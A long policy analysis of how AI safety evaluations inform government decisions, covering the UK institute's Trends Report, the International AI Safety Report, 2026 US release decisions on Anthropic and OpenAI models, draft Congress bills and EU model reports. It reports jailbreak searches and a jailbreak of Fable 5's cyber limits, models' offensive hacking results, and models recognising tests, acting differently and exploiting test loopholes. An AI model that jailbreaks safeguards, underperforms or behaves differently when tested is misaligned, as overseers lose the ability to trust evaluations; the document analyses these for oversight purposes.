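To test safeguards, the institute's experts look for a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of forbidden request. They found one for every system they tested, so the report compares how long the search took. On one model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. On another, released six months later, the work took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new technique.

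The comparison covers only two models and only requests about biological misuse, which companies guard against unusually well. Seven hours is also the time needed to discover the technique. Someone who later found it online could use it much faster, unless the company had fixed the weakness.

More capable models don't automatically have better safeguards. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, differences in general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The institute concludes that the effort a company puts into its defences matters most.

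### What anonymous and combined results hide

The Trends Report doesn't name models or companies, because UK AISI wanted to show trends rather than compare developers. But basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others withstood attacks for hours, and a department choosing between two of these systems would need to know how each one did. Publishing names would also put pressure on the companies with weak safeguards.

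UK AISI relies on companies for early access to their models, and anonymity may have made it easier to publish any results. The May update, however, gives results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 by name.

Combined figures can also measure something other than what an official needs to know. The Trends Report puts open models 4 to 8 months behind closed ones, using outside data on general ability and software tasks. An official preparing for cyberattacks would have wanted the gap on cyber tests instead. UK AISI's own cyber tests of models from the same year showed a gap of 6 to 10 months, which it disclosed in July 2026.

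Some testing choices also affect the trend lines. For certain models released before 2025, the AI Security Institute tested a later version but plotted the result at the original release date. This makes the older models look too capable and progress look too slow. Scores also depend on elicitation. Two weeks of work on the scaffold for one leading model raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The institute acknowledges that it doesn't always make this effort and so may underestimate what models can do.

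### The factsheet and the press release

The UK government published two shorter documents on 18 December 2025, the same day as the Trends Report. One, a factsheet titled *AI Security Institute* (2025), lists the subjects of the tests but not their results or limitations. Much of it describes government policy, such as research funding and cooperation with security agencies, but readers can't tell from it whether the tests support that policy.

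The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, is more informative. It keeps most of the main numbers and the most important caveat, that the tests neither predict the future nor assess real-world risk. However, it changes several of the report's findings.

| Trends Report | Press release |
|---|---|
| Two models differed 40-fold in the time needed to find a biological-misuse jailbreak | "Roughly 40-fold improvement" between "model generations" |
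| Expert cyber tasks typically need more than 10 years' experience | "Up to 10 years of experience" |
| Novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI | Such work "would previously have been out of reach" |
| No deliberate underperformance found in 2,700 transcripts, though a few models noticed the test and acted differently | No models "showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour" |

The first change could mislead a minister most, because it suggests that safeguards in general are quickly getting stronger. The press release adds that every system remains vulnerable and that protection varies between companies. The last change applies the result of a search for one kind of misbehaviour to every kind. The institute had also warned that its monitoring might miss some cases.

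UK AISI said it would publish regular editions of the Trends Report, but there seems to be no second one yet. In October 2026, the institute's homepage still linked to the report at the same address. The institute has published its newer results as posts on single topics, so anyone who reads only the report will miss the faster cyber trend.

### Who writes and checks the International Report

Governments at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England, asked for a shared account of the science. The first edition of the resulting International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025, and the second on 3 February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Yoshua Bengio chairs the project and has final responsibility for the text.

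Twenty-nine countries, including China, India and the UK, nominated members of an advisory panel, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States was not among them, and it commented on drafts but declined to back the final version.

Outside specialists review early drafts. Senior researchers, companies, civil society organisations and the panel then review a combined draft. The companies include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so developers comment on a text about their own products. The writers decide which comments to accept, and neither companies nor governments can veto a finding. UK AISI staff help run the secretariat, so the two overviews are not completely separate sources.

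The 2026 International AI Safety Report is about 220 pages long, with a three-page executive summary. Each section lists the main challenges for policymakers and the gaps in the evidence. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the subject to risks that arise at the frontier of AI and dropped topics from the first edition such as copyright and environmental damage.

### New measurements and published research

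A review of published work can cover questions that no test of a model could settle. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that economists disagree about whether new jobs will make up for those lost to AI. Readers can also check the original studies, whereas they can't check UK AISI's most sensitive tasks, which it keeps secret. But a review inherits the weaknesses of the studies it cites, and it can't include results from experiments nobody has run.

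The two overviews can appear to disagree when they measure different things. The International AI Safety Report states that agents can "reliably" complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, while the Trends Report cites tasks that take an hour. Both can be right, because the models UK AISI tested completed the hour-long tasks only a little over 40% of the time, which is too low to count as reliable. An official who quotes a task length from either document should quote the success rate with it.

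Reviews also take time to write. The Trends Report came out less than three weeks after the International Report's cut-off for evidence. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained why they had started publishing shorter Key Updates between editions. The first, in October 2025, covered capabilities and put the best models' score on a set of real software problems at over 60%, but PR Newswire reported that the score had passed 70% by the time the update came out.

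The second Key Update, published in November 2025, covered safeguards and risk management. The Australian government's page *Second key update* (2025), last revised in June 2026, mentions only two Key Updates. None seem to have been published since the 2026 edition of the report. The evidence in that edition is now at least a year old and predates both Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3.

### The evidence dilemma

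AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their effects on society accumulates slowly. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may impose rules that are ineffective or harmful. If it waits for conclusive evidence, people may suffer harm that it could have prevented.

A simple calculation shows where people disagree. Let p be the probability that a danger is real, H the net benefit of an early rule if it is, and C the cost of the rule if it isn't. Acting early is better on average when

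pH > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(C + H).

If the benefit would be nine times the cost, a 10% chance of danger is enough to justify the rule. If the two are equal, the chance has to be above 50%. Two officials who read the same test results can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about H or C, which capability tests don't measure.

The formula leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence. Waiting is worthwhile only if that evidence is likely to arrive before the harm. For biological risk it often won't, because laboratory trials are slow. The downside of acting early is also smaller when the decision is easy to reverse. A company can loosen a filter far more quickly than a parliament can amend a law, so the dilemma was less severe for Anthropic and OpenAI when they added safeguards in 2025 than it would be for a legislature.

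Another way to reduce the problem is to agree now on what to do if a test result reaches a given threshold. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, highlights such "if-then" commitments in a foreword to the International Report. They let a government prepare a response without imposing it too soon. But they work only if the tests can detect the danger. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so a dangerous model might stay below the threshold.

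### Whether to recommend policies

The strongest reason for leaving recommendations out of the International AI Safety Report is that countries can agree on evidence without agreeing on laws. China and the UK both nominated members of the report's advisory panel, and proposed rules could have turned the panel's technical review into a negotiation. Recommendations might also lead people who dislike them to distrust the findings.

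In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that slow progress on managing the risks "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". Speaking as a researcher and not as chair, he added that an international agreement would be in countries' rational interest. Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers, told China Daily that policymakers should prioritize understanding the situation better, whatever their policy views.

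The case for naming options is that a minister who receives only findings has to get the options from somebody else, possibly a lobbyist. Wei's advice at RAND was to measure things that policymakers can act on, and Leicht's call for plain recommendations has the same aim.

A report could also set out several options, with the evidence for and against each, and leave the choice to officials. Bengio and colleagues already do part of this in the last of their three chapters, which reviews ways of managing risk, including incident reporting, technical safeguards and stronger infrastructure. They write in their summary that combining several methods "offers more robust risk management", which many readers will take as advice.

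UK AISI published its advice separately from the Trends Report. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes the technical practices that the institute thought developers most urgently needed, though the institute does not want to make them compulsory. It came out in October 2026, after the Prime Minister had promised at the UN to work towards standards for the most capable systems. Publishing advice separately lets a reader reject it and still use the test results. But this advice came ten months after the Trends Report, so an official who needed options in January would have had to look elsewhere.

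### Citation and influence

Ministers have publicly endorsed both overviews. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, praised the Trends Report in the press release and, like Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the International Report. The factsheet says the Trends Report is meant to "inform policy decisions". The Australian government's page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) presents the findings and names the country's representative on the panel. It helps officials find the report but doesn't show that any of them used it.

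Similar wording is weak evidence of influence. In May 2026 UK AISI wrote that cyber task lengths were doubling in "months, not years". In June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated in "months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). A connection is plausible because the British agency works closely with UK AISI, but the phrase is common and the agencies had plenty of other evidence for their warning.

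The International Report has a newer counterpart in the first report of the UN's scientific panel. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in July 2026, drew on the panel's report, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Bengio and colleagues had narrowed the International Report's subject partly to complement the panel's work.

The clearest case of a British test leading to official action comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre rather than from either overview. On 1 December 2026, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had just solved the hardest hacking test UK AISI had built, and the agency called this a significant step up. The agency told organisations to expose fewer systems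 to the internet and to install security updates within hours. It could act because the result was new and the defence was obvious.

Showing that an overview influenced a decision would require a record of which finding officials relied on and what they would have done without it. The endorsements and web pages contain no such record. Influence on British decisions would be especially hard to trace because officials had access to many of UK AISI's results before the public did, and those results may have changed decisions months before the Trends Report came out.

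## The 2026 US decisions on releasing Anthropic and OpenAI models

An evaluation's influence is easier to trace when a decision concerns one model and has a date. American companies and officials made several such decisions between April and July 2026. The public knows the dates of these decisions but much less about the tests behind them.

| Date | Decision | Public test evidence | Reported but unpublished evidence | Government's stated reason |
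|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and limits access | Anthropic's system card; UK AISI's results soon after | None known | None; the company decided |
| 2 June | President orders a classified benchmark and early government access | UK AISI's results on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | CAISI's pre-release tests | "New national security considerations" |
| 12 June | Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None from the government | A jailbreak of Fable 5 | National security |
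| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to approved partners | OpenAI's own tests | CAISI's review | Unclear |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts its controls on Fable 5 | One success rate for a new filter | CAISI's test of that filter | Progress on safeguards |
| 8 July | Officials clear GPT-5.6 for general release | OpenAI's own tests | CAISI's review | Unclear |

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5: similar results, different releases

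Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of safety concerns, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The most detailed outside evidence on the model's hacking skills came from Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

The institute first gave Mythos Preview capture-the-flag challenges. On expert-level ones, which no model could complete before April 2025, it succeeded 73% of the time, averaged over five runs of up to 50 million tokens each. It then became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack that the institute later used to test Kimi K3. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Its seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps.

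As in the later test of Kimi K3, nobody was defending the network, so a real company would be harder to attack. But the model's results were still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker who used more tokens could expect better results. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access, but the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

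Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", the range that imitates industrial control systems. It got stuck in the office-computer part, so the failure was poor evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, which the institute tested in May, completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. With only ten attempts per version, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be chance. Completing Cooling Tower was new, and that result was more important for a water company.

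OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level of hacking skill in the institute's tests, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, which gives a 95% interval of about 6% to 51% for its true completion rate. That overlaps with the interval of 11% to 60% for the first version of Mythos Preview, so this test could not separate the two models. But anybody could use GPT-5.5, as security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026).

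The scores are too close to explain why one model was on general sale and the other wasn't. The companies may have trusted their filters to different degrees, or Anthropic may have been more cautious. The ranges don't test filters, so an official deciding on a release would need other evidence about the filters. The institute's results did support its advice to organisations to install updates, control access and keep logs.

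### Testing agreements and an executive order

CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. It made similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes unusually deep access to developers' models. Developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, staff from other agencies can take part, and testing can happen on classified systems. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The announcement names none of the models and gives no results. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling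 Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency either. CAISI has published scores for some American models, but as comparisons in its reports on Chinese models.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to produce two things. One was a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet it, after consulting other officials. The other was a voluntary framework with three steps:

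1. A developer asks the government whether a model in development is covered.
2. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days.
3. The two choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. Under the order, this section also cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing.

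The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was dangerous solely because of its skill in biology would not meet the order's definition. CAISI has a smaller role than its agreements might suggest, because the order includes its parent agency, NIST, only as one of several bodies to consult.

Developers may learn little about their results. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, notes that the government will share its assessments only "as appropriate" and has set no deadline for responding. A company that disagrees with its designation would struggle to challenge a standard it can't read. The Congressional Research Service says that the scheme could miss risks if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short.

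The order cites no test result. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical account from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, traces the order to the announcement of Mythos in April. The timing and the order's focus on hacking make that plausible, but it isn't known which evaluations officials had read, or whether CAISI's unpublished evaluations reached similar conclusions to Britain's.

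### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different, compulsory power to require Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for anyone who was not a US national. Anthropic had launched Fable 5, a version of its Mythos models for general use, only three days earlier, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers and kept its other models running.

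Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government has not published this directive. By Anthropic's account, officials were concerned about a jailbreak that got past Fable 5's limits on cybersecurity tasks such as finding flaws in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda, reports a second concern, that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models.

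The two risks call for different evidence. A test of the jailbreak would show how often it worked and what an attacker gained. To check Anthropic's objection that other companies' models could do the same things, an evaluator would run the same requests on those models and publish the comparison. The second risk depends on who can get an account and what they would do with it, which no benchmark measures. Without the directive or any test report, outsiders can't tell how much weight officials gave each risk. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

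Commerce partly lifted the controls on 26 June by letting Anthropic give both models to specific trusted partners, including those partners' foreign employees. It lifted them for Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model was available again the next day. The stated reason was progress on safeguards and on reducing the risk of diversion to other users.

The only public number, given in the first section, is that the retrained filter blocked the technique at issue in more than 99% of attempts. CAISI would have needed about 300 attempts with no failures to support that claim with 95% confidence, and the number of attempts isn't public. If a filter blocks 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once, unless the company notices and closes the account. The figure covers one technique, so it is weak evidence about other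 techniques. It does make the return of Fable 5 easier to assess than its withdrawal, for which there is no number.

### Thirteen days of limited access to GPT-5.6

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Commerce relaxed the controls on Anthropic. OpenAI had not planned to restrict the model, according to a Politico report relayed in PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. It did so after a request from the White House, and told the government which partners had access. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said that it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default, but that cooperating was the best way to a wider release.

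Officials approved the general launch on 8 July, and it took place the next day. The public evidence came from OpenAI's own tests, such as those on browser bugs. CAISI's results are not public, and OpenAI cited the government's request but no test result when it explained the limited launch.

The known facts fit at least three explanations for the delay in releasing GPT-5.6. The model may have scored high enough to worry officials, who then wanted defenders to have it first. CAISI may have needed more time to finish testing. Or officials may have had no worrying result and acted cautiously after the dispute over Fable 5. If the first explanation is right, other developers should expect a delay whenever a model reaches a similar score. If the second is right, they could avoid a delay by sending CAISI their models earlier. If the third is right, they would have no basis for planning.

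Officials probably did not base the decision on a finished threshold, because the order's deadline for setting one was 1 August. Coleman notes in *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (2026) that the public launch came weeks before the framework was final. Officials may have used a draft.

Some critics call the arrangement de facto licensing. On the day of the limited launch, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as a preapproval system that companies could not refuse in practice. The Center for American Progress agrees that no single step amounts to a licence, but argues that the steps together do, because the action against Anthropic works as a threat to other companies. The order's text contradicts this reading, and OpenAI agreed to the request. But a company can't be sure it is free to refuse when the government has just taken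 a competitor's models offline.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete but would not describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through it with selected companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports some of the contents, as described by people briefed on the meetings.

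By their account, the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national security risks, but it defines neither term clearly. Companies should submit models nearly ready for release. During the review, employee access would be limited, and detailed logs would record who uses the model. The framework excludes open-weight models, so it would not have covered Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that some companies also fear this exclusion, because customers may prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Another Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September, quotes a source who summed up the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean".

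The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the documents on 7 August and then sued, as Allen explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government first produced 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", Marcus writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. The administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

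The refusal came in a letter of 30 October with an index of what the government was withholding, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes. It lists 30 records with 60 pages in total:

- the framework itself, seven pages dated 31 July
- a draft executive order from 24 May, which the government cites as its record of the legal authority for the scheme
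- 28 messages to AI companies, dated 25 June to 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model

The earliest message dates from the day before OpenAI's limited launch and the partial return of Anthropic's models. It may concern one of these releases, but the letter doesn't identify the companies or models.

Protect Democracy's narrowed request covers the framework, the list of trusted partners, the legal authority and the terms of a related clearinghouse for software flaws, but not test results. Even if the group won completely in court, outsiders still couldn't check what GPT-5.6 scored or whether Fable 5 was more dangerous than the models that stayed online.

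*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article, lists other unknowns, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent analyses. The question about foreign governments matters a great deal for public evidence, because the British institute depends on companies for early access. If the framework closed off that access, Americans would lose one of their best sources on American models.

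### The case for secrecy

The government has a good reason to hide the test tasks, since publishing them would risk contamination. A task based on an unpatched flaw would also be useful to criminals. The government also has some reason to hide the exact threshold, since a developer that knew the threshold could tune a model to score just below it.

Companies also have confidential information. The government says it drew up the lists of trusted partners from customer lists that companies gave it in confidence. Developers might also share less about an unreleased model if they expected competitors to read it, and the scheme depends on their willingness to take part.

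Secrecy can also save time. Officials cleared GPT-5.6 after a 13-day wait. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 took a month, so if CAISI had needed to finish a similar report before the clearance, the wait would have more than doubled.

These arguments are weaker for the framework than for the tests. In August The Next Web reported that the framework was not classified, though the benchmark and threshold were. An official said that its unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In October the government withheld the framework, partly under an exemption for classified information, and argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Officials may have classified some of it in between, but at least ten weeks earlier they had gone through the same document with several competing companies.

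Semafor published a different defence, that there is little worth hiding because the science of testing is so immature. If so, publishing the framework would do little harm, and it would show companies and Congress how uncertain the basis for these decisions is.

A partial solution is to keep the tests secret but publish the rule for who takes them. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a public screening rule based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review. The government could also publish a short statement after each decision, giving the type of test, the broad result and the reason for acting. The British institute's report on Mythos Preview gave scores, budgets and caveats without revealing the solutions, and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 took only a week. The need for speed or security would not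 have prevented the US government from publishing a similar page on GPT-5.6 in July.

### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

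| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main backer | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Role of evaluations | Inform the regulator, without binding federal safety standards | Come before a required approval | Government evaluators work inside AI companies |
| Power over releases | Can block a dangerous model | An advanced model needs approval first | Can block a dangerous model and require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

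Each proposal would move decisions from an improvised process towards one set out in law, with a civilian regulator. According to Nolan, Trahan argued in August that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

The bills differ most in what happens when the evidence is unclear. Under the MONITOR Act, a model would stay off the market until the regulator approved it, so an unfinished test would delay the release. The developer would have a strong reason to provide access and information quickly, but a slow or understaffed regulator could hold back a harmless model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to act to stop a release, so a model would tend to be released even if its tests were unfinished. Without binding standards, the regulator might also have trouble explaining why one score justified blocking a release and another didn't, a problem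 much like the one Anthropic complained of in June.

Evaluators placed inside companies, as the draft SAFE AI Act proposes, could see models long before release and follow how staff use them internally. Nolan notes that earlier governance proposals often overlooked internal use. The evaluators would need protection from company pressure, and outsiders would still depend on what they chose to publish. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others, which would give companies their own reason to test for such behaviour.

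Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports the British institute's February estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 14-fold in 18 months. A bill that specified particular tests or scores would be out of date before it applied, so the regulator would need authority to replace them.

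A government with the power to test and block models doesn't necessarily have to publish the results. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure whenever the government restricts a model, and to let companies challenge the restriction in court. Anthropic asked for something similar in June, accepting that the government should be able to block unsafe models but calling for a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). A court could judge the technical facts only if the regulator had recorded them, including the test, the result and the threshold that applied at the time.

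Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders after it receives a report of a serious incident, according to Tech Policy Press. In the EU, providers of the most powerful models already must report serious incidents to regulators.

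## The EU's required model reports

The European Union already has much of what the three American bills would create. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can test those models itself and restrict them. Developers can show that they comply by sending the Commission's AI Office a Model Report.

### Which developers the duties cover

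The duties apply to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A provider is roughly a company that develops a model and offers it in the EU. According to the law firm Steptoe's guide, *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a model belongs to this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes that a model meets the first condition if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Companies can contest this presumption by showing that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

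The threshold is easy to apply because a company knows how much computing power it used to train a model before anyone tests it. But more models pass a fixed threshold every year, including many that are no longer at the frontier. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's guidance on these duties assumed that the duties would cover only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update the threshold or consider criteria based on capability.

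Article 55 of the Act requires these companies to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They also have to test the models adversarially, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The article doesn't specify how good a test has to be or what a company should report about it.

### A voluntary way to meet a compulsory duty

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, fills in those details. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments and is the only one of the three chapters written specifically for models with systemic risk. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, was one of the chapter's chairs.

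Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, but the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties, and under Article 55 they must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" unless they follow a recognised European standard.

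*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Meta declined to sign. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba, whose open-weight models worried American officials in 2026, aren't on the list either, so the Code's reporting rules don't bind them.

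### What the Model Report contains

Signatories first write a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and describes the safeguards each tier would require.

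In the Model Report, a signatory then applies its framework to a particular model. Suppose the invented model from the first section, which wrote working exploits for 83 of 100 flaws in water companies' gateway software, belongs to a signatory. Under the company's framework, the next cyber tier starts at 90 out of 100.

| Part of the report | What the Code asks for | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
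| Model description | How the company built the model, what it can do, its expected uses and the rules it should follow | A coding model that the company runs on its own servers |
| Reasons for going ahead | Why the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin, and what would change that conclusion | 83 is below the tier of 90; better tools could raise the score |
| Evaluations | All relevant results, with methods, scoring, elicitation, human comparisons and at least five random samples from each test | The score, the test settings and five transcripts |
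| Safeguards | What each measure does and where it fails, plus protection against theft of the model | A filter that blocks requests to write exploits |
| External reports | Available reports from outside evaluators, or the reason there was no outside evaluation | A security firm's report and the reasons for choosing that firm |
| Future changes | Plans for the next six months and any development that changes the wider risk | Longer working sessions for the agent |

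The company has to update the report if it has reason to think that its justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident. If it changes the model in a way that undermines the justification, it has to finish updating the report before releasing the change. It also has to update reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each update lists what changed and why.

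The AI Office receives the full report by the day the model is released. It can give a company acting in good faith up to 15 more business days if the company sends an interim report at once. The interim report must give the reasons for going ahead with the release but need not include the evaluation results, so the AI Office may receive the company's conclusion up to three weeks before the evidence.

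Companies can't remove anything from the AI Office's copy of a model report unless national security law requires it. This exception could matter for American developers, because the US government now has a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities. A company might be unable to tell the EU how its model scored on that benchmark.

The public sees much less. Signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards. The summary must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards in general terms, but it doesn't have to include scores.

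### Evaluation quality and outside evaluators

The Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. For internal validity, the gateway test would need enough tasks, no leaked answers and a check of the transcripts for cheating. For external validity, its machines would have to resemble those of real water companies. For reproducibility, another team would have to be able to repeat the result.

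Elicitation must be at least as good as what likely attackers could manage. If criminals could get around the model's refusals, a score that counts refusals as failures to do the task doesn't meet this standard. The company must also test its safeguards by attacking them, and the tests must be more thorough the more its case for releasing the model depends on those safeguards.

Signatories to the Code normally need independent external evaluators as well as their own teams. These evaluators must have expertise in the particular risk, experience testing models and good information security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets. They must not depend on the developer financially or operationally. The Code doesn't specify at what point fees amount to dependence, which matters for firms that rely on repeat contracts from AI companies.

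The developer must give outside evaluators adequate access, information and time. Depending on the test, access may include the model's internal activations, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most tests, twice as long as METR had for its September assessment of Mythos 5.1. The developer can't store or analyse the evaluators' questions without permission, so it can't use them to train the next model.

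Under one of the two exceptions, a company can go ahead without outside evaluators if it searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that qualifies as a safe reference. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. Once the company has assessed and reported on the new model, it can apparently use it as the reference for the next one. Small increases could therefore add up without outside testing, which is the kind of build-up that fixed thresholds should prevent. The AI Office could close this gap by asking companies to compare each new model with the last one that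 outsiders tested.

### From a cyber score to a decision

The Commission publishes the Act's current text article by article. Article 91 covers requests for information, Article 92 evaluations by the AI Office, and Article 93 measures against a model.

The AI Office could accept the report on the gateway test. This requires no formal power, because the Code doesn't require the AI Office's approval before a release. The score of 83% and its entire 95% confidence interval (74% to 89%) are below the company's tier of 90%.

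But suppose that 10 of the 17 failures were refusals. The model then solved 83 of the 90 tasks it attempted, or 92%, which is above the tier. The five random transcripts might not reveal this. The chance that at least one of them shows a refusal is

1 − (90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98 × 87/97 × 86/96) = 42%.

With 30 transcripts, the chance would be 98%. The AI Office could ask for more transcripts under Measure 7.3 of the Code, which obliges signatories to provide a larger random sample on request. The Commission could request other evidence, such as results without refusals, under Article 91. A company that intentionally or negligently gives incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine under Article 101.

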